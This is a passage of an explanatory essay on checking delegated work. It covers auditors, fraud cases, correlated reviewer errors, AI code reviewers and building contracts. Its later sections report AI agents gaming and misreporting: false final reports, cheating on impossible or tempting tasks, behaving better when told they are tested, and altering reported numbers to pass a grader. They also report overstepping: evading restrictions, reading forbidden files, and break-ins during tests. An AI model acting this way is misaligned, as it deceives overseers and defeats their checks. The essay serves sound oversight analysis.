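where s is the share of the first check's misses that the second check finds. When the checks are independent, s equals r2, the second check's ordinary detection rate. A principal who is choosing a second checker should care about s, and a high r2 doesn't guarantee it.

Shared blind spots can also lead a manager to underestimate how many defects remain. Suppose the work has 100 defects and two reviewers find 40 each. If the reviewers are independent and 16 of their findings are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 40 × 40 ÷ 16 = 100. If they share their blind spots and find the same 40, the estimate is 40 × 40 ÷ 40 = 40, and the manager would conclude that they had found everything when 60 defects remain.

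### Who chooses and pays the checker

The best evidence on impartiality comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants that could pollute heavily had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 plants.

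About half the plants, chosen at random, hired auditors as before. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Technicians then repeated the measurements at some of the plants, a procedure known as back-checking. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old arrangement, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust in the exhaust), when 59% did. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

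The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. This drop is modest compared with the differences between plants, but it shows that honest checking can improve the work itself when someone with the power to punish reads the results. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the back-checks or the central pool.

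Who pays the auditor can have a much smaller effect. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did (about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5). They also reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Better-trained teams reported more violations, as did teams that included women.

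These comparisons control for lasting differences between factories, but nobody assigned the payer at random. The audits all came from one large firm with its own procedures, while in Gujarat each plant could look for an obliging auditor. Nobody repeated the inspections, so the figures count the violations auditors reported but don't measure what share of all violations they found.

### Rules that keep checkers apart

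After the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, the United States tightened its rules on auditors through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay the firms that audit them, but executives no longer control the appointment. An independent committee of the company's board now appoints, pays and oversees the auditor, according to *SOX continues to drive confidence and trust in the capital markets* by EY, a large audit firm.

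The law also forbids auditors to sell certain other services to the companies they audit. The first on the list in OpenJurist's *15 USC 78j1*, a copy of the statute, is bookkeeping, since an auditor who kept the books would be checking its own work. SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, the regulator's summary of its 2003 rules, adds several more restrictions:

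- the audit committee must approve all the auditor's services in advance
- senior audit partners must leave a client after five or seven years, depending on their role
- a firm can't audit a company if certain of its managers worked on the firm's audit team in the past year
- an audit partner can't earn money by selling the client other services

The supply-chain study somewhat supports rotation, since returning auditors reported fewer violations. But a new auditor has to learn the business, and rotation rules leave the basic conflict of interest in place because the company still pays the firm that audits it. Gujarat's central pool removed that conflict for the plants in the experiment.

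Organizations usually rely on separation of duties, which divides a task so that nobody can complete it alone. A bank may require one employee to enter a payment and another to release it. P-SSCRM's *G.3.2 Separation of duties*, part of a framework for managing risks in bought-in software, applies this rule to contracted developers, who should not be able to move their own code into the live system. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* gives the corresponding US government guidance that staff who grant access to a system should not also run its audit functions. Separation of duties makes fraud harder because one person cannot commit it alone, but it fails if two people collude.

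Separation of duties transfers easily to AI agents because it depends on permissions that ordinary software can enforce. The manager can let an agent write migration scripts but not approve them, change the tests or edit the log. The manager should also choose the reviewer and write its instructions. An agent that could do either might run several reviewers until one approved its work, much as a plant in Gujarat could pick its auditor.

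Separate permissions don't produce separate judgments, however, if the same model both writes the code and approves it.

### Programs that fail together

Long before language models existed, engineers tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are unrelated, two particular versions will both fail on only one input in a million.

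In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst handled 99% of cases correctly. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

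Some students made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in either of two orders. About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults tended to be more obscure. Students at both universities also made some of the same mistakes, so a common teacher doesn't explain them.

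The programs were short, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson conclude only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that they are useless. The issue has become practical again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes, language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. The manager who has five agents repeat the migration is using the same method, and should check some of the balances that all five agree on.

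### How often AI models share errors

Language models learn from much of the same public text and code, so models from different companies may share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

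*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Replacing a weak reviewer with a strong one may therefore raise the detection rate while making the reviewer's misses more like those of the agent that did the work. The stronger reviewer will usually still be worth having, but the second check may add less than one would expect from the reviewer's score.

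A recent experiment on code review lets us count shared misses. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All the changes had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers.

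Every model at every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes. Opus, the strongest, accepted 37 of the 55 wrong changes at low effort and 25 at high effort, and rejected only 2 of the 35 correct changes at each setting. The published counts also show how many wrong changes got past two reviews by the same model. The table compares this number with the number the independence formula predicts.

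| Model | Missed at medium effort | Missed at high effort | Missed by both, predicted | Missed by both, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 26 | 25 | 12 | 24 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 33 | 27 | 16 | 25 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 35 | 28 | 18 | 24 |

If a team ran both of Opus's reviews and rejected any change that either one rejected, it would miss 24 wrong changes, compared with 25 using the high-effort review alone. Repeating the same review does no better. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's high-effort reviews, and none of the verdicts changed.

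The three models also missed some of the same errors. The researchers had left three changes out of the main sample because of a software bug, and later had all three models review them at all three effort settings. Every review accepted the change, although two of the three changes were wrong. If the nine combinations of model and effort missed errors independently, all nine would accept a given wrong change less than 1% of the time. But two wrong changes are a very small sample, and all three models come from the same company.

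The table may overstate the overlap, because some of the "wrong" changes may be acceptable. An AI model judged that for 32 of the 55 changes, the original problem report may not require what the failing test checks. If so, reviewers that all accept those changes are correct. Shen also develops an AI review tool, though the results don't make such tools look good.

Memory may be one reason an agent and its reviewer miss the same errors. When Shen and colleagues gave Opus only the problem reports, it reproduced 67% of the new lines in Django's official fixes, presumably because it had seen them in training. Opus accepted 71% of the wrong changes in reviews where that memory seemed to matter, compared with 46% in the others. The difference might arise because the changes in the first group were harder, but a manager has reason to worry when the agent and its reviewer both learned from the same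 solutions.

### Models that favor their own output

An AI reviewer has no fee to lose, but it may still favor work by its own model, a bias researchers call self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve models to judge whether programs would pass particular tests. They could check each judgment by running the test. They compared how often each model wrongly passed its own failing programs with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

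Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to pass a failing program if it had written the program itself, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it rarely passed failing programs it hadn't written, and 97% of its judgments were correct overall. Four of the twelve models showed no clear bias. In a separate test of following instructions, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

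A model can show this bias without any loyalty to its own work. It may misread a problem, write a wrong program, then misread the problem again as a judge and conclude that the program is right. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) supports this explanation. Self-preference fell when the wording of answers was changed to hide who wrote them, but judges could still recognize their own answers when the answers expressed different opinions. Rewording also can't stop a judge from agreeing with an answer it would have given itself. Hiding the author's name from an AI reviewer is easy and worth doing, but the shared misunderstandings will remain.

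Self-preference is less consistent when the answers are about equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models choose between their own and other models' answers to everyday questions, using answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been lenient toward its own failed programs, was the hardest on its own answers here. Making biased judges compare the answers on five separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

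Other recent results also conflict. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compares AI judges with human ones, found self-preference in most pairings of a judge with a model from its own family. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable extra preference for a judge's own model, and its title suggests that judges favor text written by any model. If that is right, a reviewer model from a different company could still be too lenient toward an AI agent's report. A manager can't predict from a model's general ability whether it will be lenient or harsh toward its own work, and has to test it on the kind of work in question.

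### AI tools that review AI-written code

In the vendor-sponsored LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organization has coding agents review their own code. Public data also show this practice. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents and found AI reviews on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The same product wrote and reviewed the code in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with some pull requests receiving both. Self-review varied widely by product. Among the pull requests with an AI review, Copilot reviewed 96% of its own, while other products reviewed nearly all of Claude Code's.

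Reviewers didn't just approve their own product's code. Of the four products with enough data, three wrote 58% to 65% more comments per change on their own code than on other products' code, though a few heavily criticized changes accounted for most of the difference. Comment counts are a weak measure of how many defects a reviewer found, and the changes being compared also differed. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb couldn't test for correlated misses, because they didn't know how many defects the code contained or which models the products ran, and two products with different names may use the same model.

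*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that code size and complexity increased more when developers adopted an AI reviewer's suggestions than when they adopted a human's. A principal who lets one agent act on another's comments should therefore have someone review the final version as well as the first draft.

For the migration, the manager could use a reviewer built on another company's model. This may help, as it did in one test where pooled AI reviewers caught 93 of 100 planted errors and the best single reviewer caught 71. A check that doesn't use a language model is likely to help more. A script that compares balances doesn't interpret records the way a language model does, and a clerk who has worked with the old system for ten years may know that two customers are named Maria Lopez.

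The manager can also measure s directly. Suppose someone plants 50 wrong merges in a copy of the data and the first reviewer finds 35. The manager then gives the same copy to the second reviewer and counts how many of the 15 missed merges it finds. If it finds 9, s is 60%, and both reviewers miss 6 of the 50. If it finds only 1, the second review adds little, even if it also found 34 of the other 35. This is a small back-check of the kind used in Gujarat.

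### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both brought outside evaluators into their organizations in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members from the nonprofit METR would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four works within an agreed scope.

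Such access addresses the problem of hidden information described at the start. An outsider who receives only a finished model must judge it much as a peer reviewer judges a manuscript, while someone inside can see how the company trained and tested it. The companies still keep some control over what the public learns. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and it gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Readers could better trust a redacted report if the evaluator could say how much was removed and whether the missing material affected the conclusions.

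Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Examiners at US national banks work for a federal agency that charges the banks fees, an arrangement similar to Gujarat's central pool. A bank can't choose its examiner, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators. METR has said in the past that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. The independence of the other assessors depends partly on who pays them and who can end the agreement. An assessor may also have financial ties to a competitor of the company it assesses. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses one of Anthropic's main competitors.

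Using several evaluators may also make it less likely that they all miss the same problem. Goodfire studies what happens inside a model, while Apollo is best known for testing whether models deceive their users, so one may catch a problem that the other misses. METR works with both companies, which makes its findings easier to compare, but it could miss the same problem at both.

These evaluators examine developers and their models, not individual pieces of an agent's work. They might report that a model tends to leave failed steps out of its summaries, and the manager would then know to search the log for them. But METR won't check whether the agent merged the right customers.

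## Deception that passed review

The 50 wrong merges that the manager plants to test the two reviewers are errors, like nearly all the defects counted so far. Where a worker makes an error doesn't depend on what will be checked, but someone who sets out to deceive works out what the checker will examine and makes that part look right.

Suppose the contractor has lost the payment histories of 300 customers. After an honest accident, their balances are wrong, and a script that compares old and new balances flags all 300. But a contractor who wants to hide the loss can give each customer one invented payment that brings the balance to the right figure, and the same script then flags none of them.

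Average detection rates mislead in a similar way. If a tired reviewer finds 90% of the defects in the first half of the files and 10% of those in the second, the average is 50% when defects are spread evenly. A contractor who knows this can put a false entry in the second half and face only a 10% chance of being caught. Planted-error studies therefore tend to overstate the protection against fraud, especially when the contractor knows the check well.

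A random sample drawn after delivery works better. If the manager checks 300 of the 212,000 customers, there is a 35% chance that the sample includes at least one of the 300 customers with an invented payment, regardless of how the contractor chose them. But the manager has to trace the payments back to the old database, because the new one contains the invented payments.

Most people who commit fraud try to conceal it. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly collects cases that its members have worked on. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people cheated the organizations they worked for. The culprit created false paper documents in 39% of the cases and altered real ones in 33%. Only 11% involved no concealment.

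### What the checkers did not see

Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, announced a series of spectacular results around 2000, including transistors made from a single layer of molecules. Reviewers at leading journals saw clean graphs that agreed well with theory. They did not ask for the raw measurements, and Schön's co-authors had not witnessed the key experiments. Reviewers check whether a result makes sense, and data invented to match a theory usually passes that check.

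Other laboratories tried and failed to reproduce Schön's results, but a failure could mean that the second team lacked the skill. In spring 2002, after a tip from inside Bell Labs, the physicists Lydia Sohn and Paul McEuen noticed that graphs of different devices contained identical noise. Random noise doesn't repeat, so at least one of the graphs had to be false. Bell Labs appointed an outside committee, which asked for the laboratory notebooks and data files. Schön had kept no proper notebooks and had deleted most of the files. The committee found misconduct in 16 of 24 allegations, in work done between 1998 and 2001. Schön admitted mistakes but maintained that the effects were real.

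The Surgisphere affair ended much sooner. In May 2020 The Lancet published a study that linked hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors were trying against Covid-19, to a higher death rate. The study reported on 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals, using a database owned by Surgisphere, a small company whose founder was one of the study's four authors. The World Health Organization suspended its trial of the drug within days. The journal's reviewers had seen summary tables, but nobody outside the company had checked the patient records, and the paper did not name the hospitals.

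More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter questioning the data, and The Guardian reported that the study counted more Covid-19 deaths in Australia than the country had recorded. The other three authors then arranged an independent audit. Surgisphere declined to share the full data, citing confidentiality, and the three withdrew the paper 13 days after it appeared. The founder defended the database. Intent to deceive has not been proven, but no outsider has publicly confirmed that the records existed as described.

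The German payments company Wirecard claimed to have 1.9 billion euros in bank accounts in Asia, managed by trustees. EY had audited the company for about a decade. According to the Financial Times, EY did not ask a Singapore bank directly for three years whether it held a large part of this money, and relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard. In June 2020 two banks in the Philippines, where the money was by then supposed to be, said the documents were false and Wirecard was not a customer. The company conceded that the 1.9 billion euros probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days. EY said it had been the victim of an elaborate fraud.

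German prosecutors say Wirecard's accounts were false from 2015 onward. The Financial Times began publishing doubts about the company that year, and later received documents from a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office. Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, also published accusations. Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning new bets against the shares and filing a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists.

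Enron built its deception around an accounting threshold. It kept debts off its books by placing them in partnerships, which the rules allowed if outsiders had put up at least 3% of a partnership's capital. One partnership, Chewco, had about $383 million, so it needed $11.5 million from outsiders. It had the money on paper, but under a side agreement, cash set aside for the outsiders covered $6.6 million of their stake, so they had only about 1.3% of the capital at risk. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, later told Congress that the company had not shown it this agreement. In November 2001 Enron reduced the profits it had reported since 1997 by $586 million, and it went bankrupt the next month.

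*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traces the exposure of Enron's fraud to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, which questioned the accounting of energy traders in 2000. Many accounts credit Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president who warned the company's chairman in August 2001.

Careful readers found signs of trouble in Schön's graphs and in Surgisphere's death counts, but only after the journals had published them. To settle the question earlier, reviewers and auditors needed evidence they had not seen, such as Schön's data files or a letter from Wirecard's bank. Asking for it would have been little trouble compared with the damage, but it would have shown distrust of a star physicist or a valued client.

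### Who finds fraud

Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's cases, internal audit 15%, managers reviewing the work 13%, and external auditors no more than 3%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. The typical fraud had lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and one in twenty had lasted more than five years. The typical financial statement fraud had lasted 24 months.

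These shares are not detection rates. External auditors look for misstatements large enough to matter to investors, and the median loss in these cases was $104,000, which a large company's auditor could reasonably ignore. ACFE also has no record of frauds that the prospect of an audit deterred or that nobody discovered.

Organizations with a hotline or another formal way to report suspicions had a median loss of $100,000 and caught the fraud after 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. Better-run organizations are more likely to have a hotline, so the hotline may explain only part of the difference. Still, tips uncover more frauds than any other source, and a channel for them costs little.

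Auditors do somewhat better when the frauds are large. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news reports on each case to identify who first set its exposure in motion. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, financial analysts about 14%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, the SEC 7% and shareholders 3%. Weighting the cases by the fines and settlements that followed raised the media's share to 24%.

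Employees often learn about a fraud through their normal work, while a lawyer or a regulator has to go looking for it. Financial rewards also encourage employees to report fraud. Under a US law, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. This reward matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries.

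Without such a reward, people who speak up mostly end up worse off. Dyck and colleagues found that 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties. Auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than auditors who did not, and they did not gain a significant amount of new business. But journalists who broke such a story tended to find better jobs.

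Auditors' performance can change, however. After the scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, a new auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and their share of the exposures rose from 6% to 24%. The scandals had also frightened auditors, so the standard may not have caused all of the increase.

### How much fraud nobody finds

All these figures cover only frauds that were found. To estimate how many were not, the same three economists used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large American public companies when the Enron scandal broke. Those companies all had to find new auditors, who had every reason to examine the old books closely, and journalists and short sellers were searching the same companies for another fraud like Enron's. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared how often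 frauds surfaced at these companies and at others, counting only frauds that had begun before the extra scrutiny.

If p is the share of companies committing fraud, d the normal chance of detection and e the chance under extra scrutiny, then

share exposed at other companies = p × d

share exposed at former Andersen clients = p × e

Dividing the first by the second gives d ÷ e. Because e can't be more than 1, d is at most this ratio. For example, if frauds surfaced at 1% of other companies and 3% of former Andersen clients, the normal detection rate would be at most one third, and exactly one third only if the extra scrutiny had exposed every fraud.

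The economists' best estimate is one third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Different definitions of misconduct gave ratios between 29% and 52%. From the best estimate, they calculate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

The method assumes that fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies before the collapse. If Andersen's clients committed more fraud, the extra exposures partly reflect that, and the real detection rate is higher than the estimate. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier research that found Andersen no less rigorous than its rivals. The frauds are also only alleged, and nearly all the cases settled before a verdict, so the data can't separate deliberate deception from gross carelessness.

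Together, the two studies give a rough estimate of how often audits expose fraud. If all detectors combined expose between a third and a half of the frauds at large companies, and auditors account for a tenth of those exposures, then auditors expose about 3% to 5% of the frauds. This leaves out the frauds that audits prevent, which may be their greater benefit, but an audit alone is unlikely to uncover a fraud already under way.

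### When an AI agent misreports its work

An AI agent can deliver a false report even though it has no bonus to protect. Developers train agents partly by giving them tasks and rewarding attempts that a grader, usually a program or another AI model, scores as successful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports how often such attempts went wrong during training.

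In 0.18% of attempts on one set of training tasks, the model's final report contradicted what it had done. For Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison, the figure was 0.59%. If 0.18% held in ordinary use, about one job in 550 would end with a plainly false report. The true rate is probably higher, because Anthropic's automated check flags only clear-cut cases. Training tasks also differ from ordinary work, so the figure may not apply to a billing migration.

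Attempts to game the task were much more common. On tasks the recent models shared, Anthropic flagged 20% to 28% of episodes because the model looked for answers or hidden tests outside the materials it was supposed to use. Anthropic cautions that whether such a search is improper often depends on the context. Few of these attempts succeeded. On a large group of coding tasks, the new model earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models.

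Some tests put more pressure on the agent. One kind gives it a coding problem with no honest solution, so the right response is to say so. Another leaves a tempting shortcut in the task to see whether the agent takes it. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, reports results for the first kind, with and without an instruction not to cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports on the second kind, with and without a sentence telling the agent that its behavior was being tested.

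| Model | Test | Cheating rate, ordinary instructions | Cheating rate, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible problem | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible problem | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Tempting shortcut | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Tempting shortcut | 34% | 7% |

The two tests differ, so only models in the same test can be compared. Newer models cheat less in both. In the last row, Fable 5.2, the strongest public model, behaved much better when it was told about the test, so a principal who announces an inspection may see better behavior than the agent shows when it doesn't expect one. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single task.

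The same post describes a deception that nearly passed review. Fable 5.2 had cheated in so few runs of a larger set of tests that peralice wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem. An automatic grader had marked some runs as cheating, but peralice at first took the marks for false alarms because the agent's account of those runs sounded innocent. A closer look at the code showed that the grader was right. The agent had reported slightly different numbers from the ones its solution used, and the difference changed what the solution did.

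### Whether the agents meant to deceive

A false report can come from confusion as easily as from deliberate deception, and the evidence on intent is mixed. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks. When METR described the behavior to o3 and asked whether it matched what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times. This suggests that o3 could recognize the behavior as unwanted, at least afterward, but it doesn't show that o3 set out to mislead anyone.

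Anthropic also examined the new model's internal activity and found signs of what it calls knowing fabrication, as it had with earlier models. But when it monitored how its own staff used the model, it found no long-running strategic deception. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model got around a restriction, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Anthropic describes these cases as the model trying to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

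This is reassuring only to the extent that the monitoring works. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing a hidden side task without being detected. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". According to Transformer, Apollo Research saw low rates of misbehavior when it tested Astra, but considered them weak evidence either way because the model so often recognized that it was being tested.

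Intent may matter less to the manager of an AI agent than to the manager of a human contractor. Training strengthens whatever satisfies the grader, including shortcuts the grader fails to notice. An agent can therefore learn to produce work that looks right where graders check, even if neither it nor anyone else planned to deceive them. Anthropic found that around half of its training tasks in which models operate a computer's screen either rewarded such shortcuts or left room for them. It has removed those tasks from future training until it can improve them.

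An agent's defects can be shaped to pass the check even when they are not lies, so a detection rate measured on randomly planted errors will also overstate the protection against them. Acceptance tests that the agent can read during the job are the weakest check. The manager should hide some tests from the agent and choose them after delivery.

### Who could expose an AI agent

Fraud usually comes to light through insiders, failed attempts to repeat the work, journalists, or people with money at stake. An agent working alone on a migration has no colleagues who might report it. Its log is the closest substitute for an insider's account. An AI monitor can read the whole log and, unlike an employee, doesn't risk its job by reporting a problem. But the monitor can only catch what the log records, and it may share the agent's blind spots. AI developers' internal checks have also missed problems.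 Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught its models' recent break-ins to outside systems during cybersecurity tests and a milder case in which Fable 5.1 read files it should not have had access to.

The principal of an AI agent has the clearest advantage in repeating the work. Physicists spent years failing to reproduce Schön's devices, partly because each attempt required rare skills and equipment, but the manager can have a fresh agent rerun the balance comparison in minutes. The second agent has no reason to arrive at figures that the first one invented, although it can repeat an honest mistake. The rerun has to start from the saved copy of the old database, because files that the first agent prepared may contain invented figures.

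Journalists and independent researchers investigate AI agents. Anyone who can buy access to a model can test it, whereas outsiders could not inspect Wirecard's bank accounts. Researchers gain a reputation from such findings, and rival developers gain customers. But they study how a model behaves in general, and nobody will write an article about one company's billing records.

A bad migration can hurt customers and the clerks who handle their complaints. They may notice a problem without knowing its cause. Similarly, an engineer found the xz backdoor, malicious code hidden in a widely used software library, while trying to find out why logins were slow. The manager can give customers and clerks one address to write to and have someone other than the agent read the messages, because an agent that answers complaints about its own migration could explain them away.

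The manager can also ask the outside party directly, which Wirecard's auditor was slow to do. A clerk could phone the customers in a random sample of the 4,000 merged records and ask each for their current address and the date and amount of their last payment. The clerk should not read out what the system shows, because if the merge was wrong, one Maria Lopez would hear about the other's bills. Customers will readily report being billed twice, but they may not mention that a debt has disappeared.

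## Pay, penalties and liability in contractor management

Phoning a sample of customers finds the wrong merges in that sample but leaves the rest uncorrected. A client who can't check everything can still influence the unchecked work by making the contractor lose money when bad work is found. Much of this happens through the contract, which sets out in advance who pays for delays, defects and unfinished work.

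Such remedies are most developed in building contracts, and software contracts borrow many of them. Suppose the company with the new billing system also hires a builder to design and build a warehouse for $1 million. The concrete floor will hide how deep the foundations go and how well the builder compacted the ground beneath them.

### The clauses of a building contract

The company pays in stages, for instance $250,000 each for the foundations, the frame, the roof and walls, and the finished building. These milestone payments keep it from paying far ahead of the work, so a builder who walks away after the foundations has received $250,000, not $1 million. Milestone payments offer little protection against a stage that only looks complete. Builders like to put a high price on the early stages, which leaves them with less to lose later.

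The company keeps back 5% of each payment, or $50,000 in all. It might release half of this retainage when it accepts the building and the rest a year later. Retainage covers unfinished jobs and small defects that the builder would otherwise be slow to fix. Because the company already holds the money, it can pay someone else to mend a gutter without going to court first, but $50,000 is not enough to rebuild the foundations.

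If the builder fails to finish, the company can claim on a performance bond. A surety, usually an insurance company or a bank, promises to pay for completion or find another builder, up to a fixed limit. The limit is usually the full contract price on American public projects, while 10% of the price is common in Britain. The surety then tries to recover its money from the builder, and often from the builder's owners personally, so it examines the builder's finances and past projects before issuing the bond. A bond is less useful in a dispute about quality, because the company generally has to establish that the builder has defaulted.

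A builder who finishes late owes liquidated damages, a daily sum that both sides agree in advance, such as $1,000, so the company doesn't have to prove what each lost day cost. American and British courts can refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to the company's interest in having the work finished on time.

During a defects period, often twelve months, the builder must repair faults for free. This covers defects that acceptance tests miss and ordinary use reveals, such as a roof that leaks in the first winter storm. But foundations that are too shallow may take ten years to crack the walls. By then the client would have to sue before the legal time limit expires and prove that the builder broke the contract.

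Because the builder also designs the warehouse, the company asks for professional indemnity insurance, which covers losses from negligent design or advice. If the builder's engineer miscalculates the load on a beam, the insurer pays for the damage up to the policy's limit. Policies generally exclude deliberate dishonesty and often exclude poor workmanship. A policy usually has to be in force when the client makes a claim, so a builder who stops paying premiums after the job may leave the client without cover.

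A contract for a billing migration could use the same clauses, with a successful trial run as the first milestone. Software suppliers commonly cap their total liability, often at the contract price, and exclude lost profits. If a $60,000 migration ruins a year of billing, the client may bear most of the loss.

### When cheating stops paying

Suppose the builder could save $50,000 by digging shallower foundations than the drawings require. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published in 1968) treats such a choice like any other economic decision. In his account, people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from the alternatives.

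Let g be the gain from cheating, p the chance that the client catches the builder and makes the penalty stick, and F everything the builder then loses. F includes repairs, damages and the profit on later jobs that clients take elsewhere. A builder who cares only about average profit has no reason to cheat when

p × F > g

If the builder gains $50,000 and has a 10% chance of being caught, F has to be more than $500,000. At exactly $500,000, the builder would break even.

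A client can raise a penalty by changing a number in the contract, whereas more inspections cost money. The condition therefore seems to favor rare checks and very large penalties, and Becker shows that this is the cheapest policy when offenders are indifferent to risk, because halving p and doubling F leaves pF unchanged.

People with experience of the courts tend to think that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. In Becker's model, this is true only of offenders who like risk. A builder close to bankruptcy may behave as if he likes risk, since a larger loss would change little for him. Becker also notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh, and a manager may hesitate to ruin a builder over one skipped test.

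Large penalties also make false alarms expensive. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest builder with probability q, honesty no longer avoids the penalty completely, and the condition becomes

(p − q) × F > g

If q is 2%, F must exceed $625,000 rather than $500,000. With a penalty of that size, an honest builder loses $12,500 on average to false accusations and will add at least that much to the price.

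Still, penalties can make a weak inspection much more effective by deterring cheating. Suppose 100 builders each have the chance to save $50,000 on foundations, and inspectors catch 10% of those who do. Without a penalty, all 100 may cheat, leaving 90 bad foundations after inspectors find ten. With a $600,000 penalty, cheating costs $60,000 on average, more than it saves. Suppose this dissuades 90 of the builders. The other ten cheat, inspectors catch one, and nine bad foundations remain.

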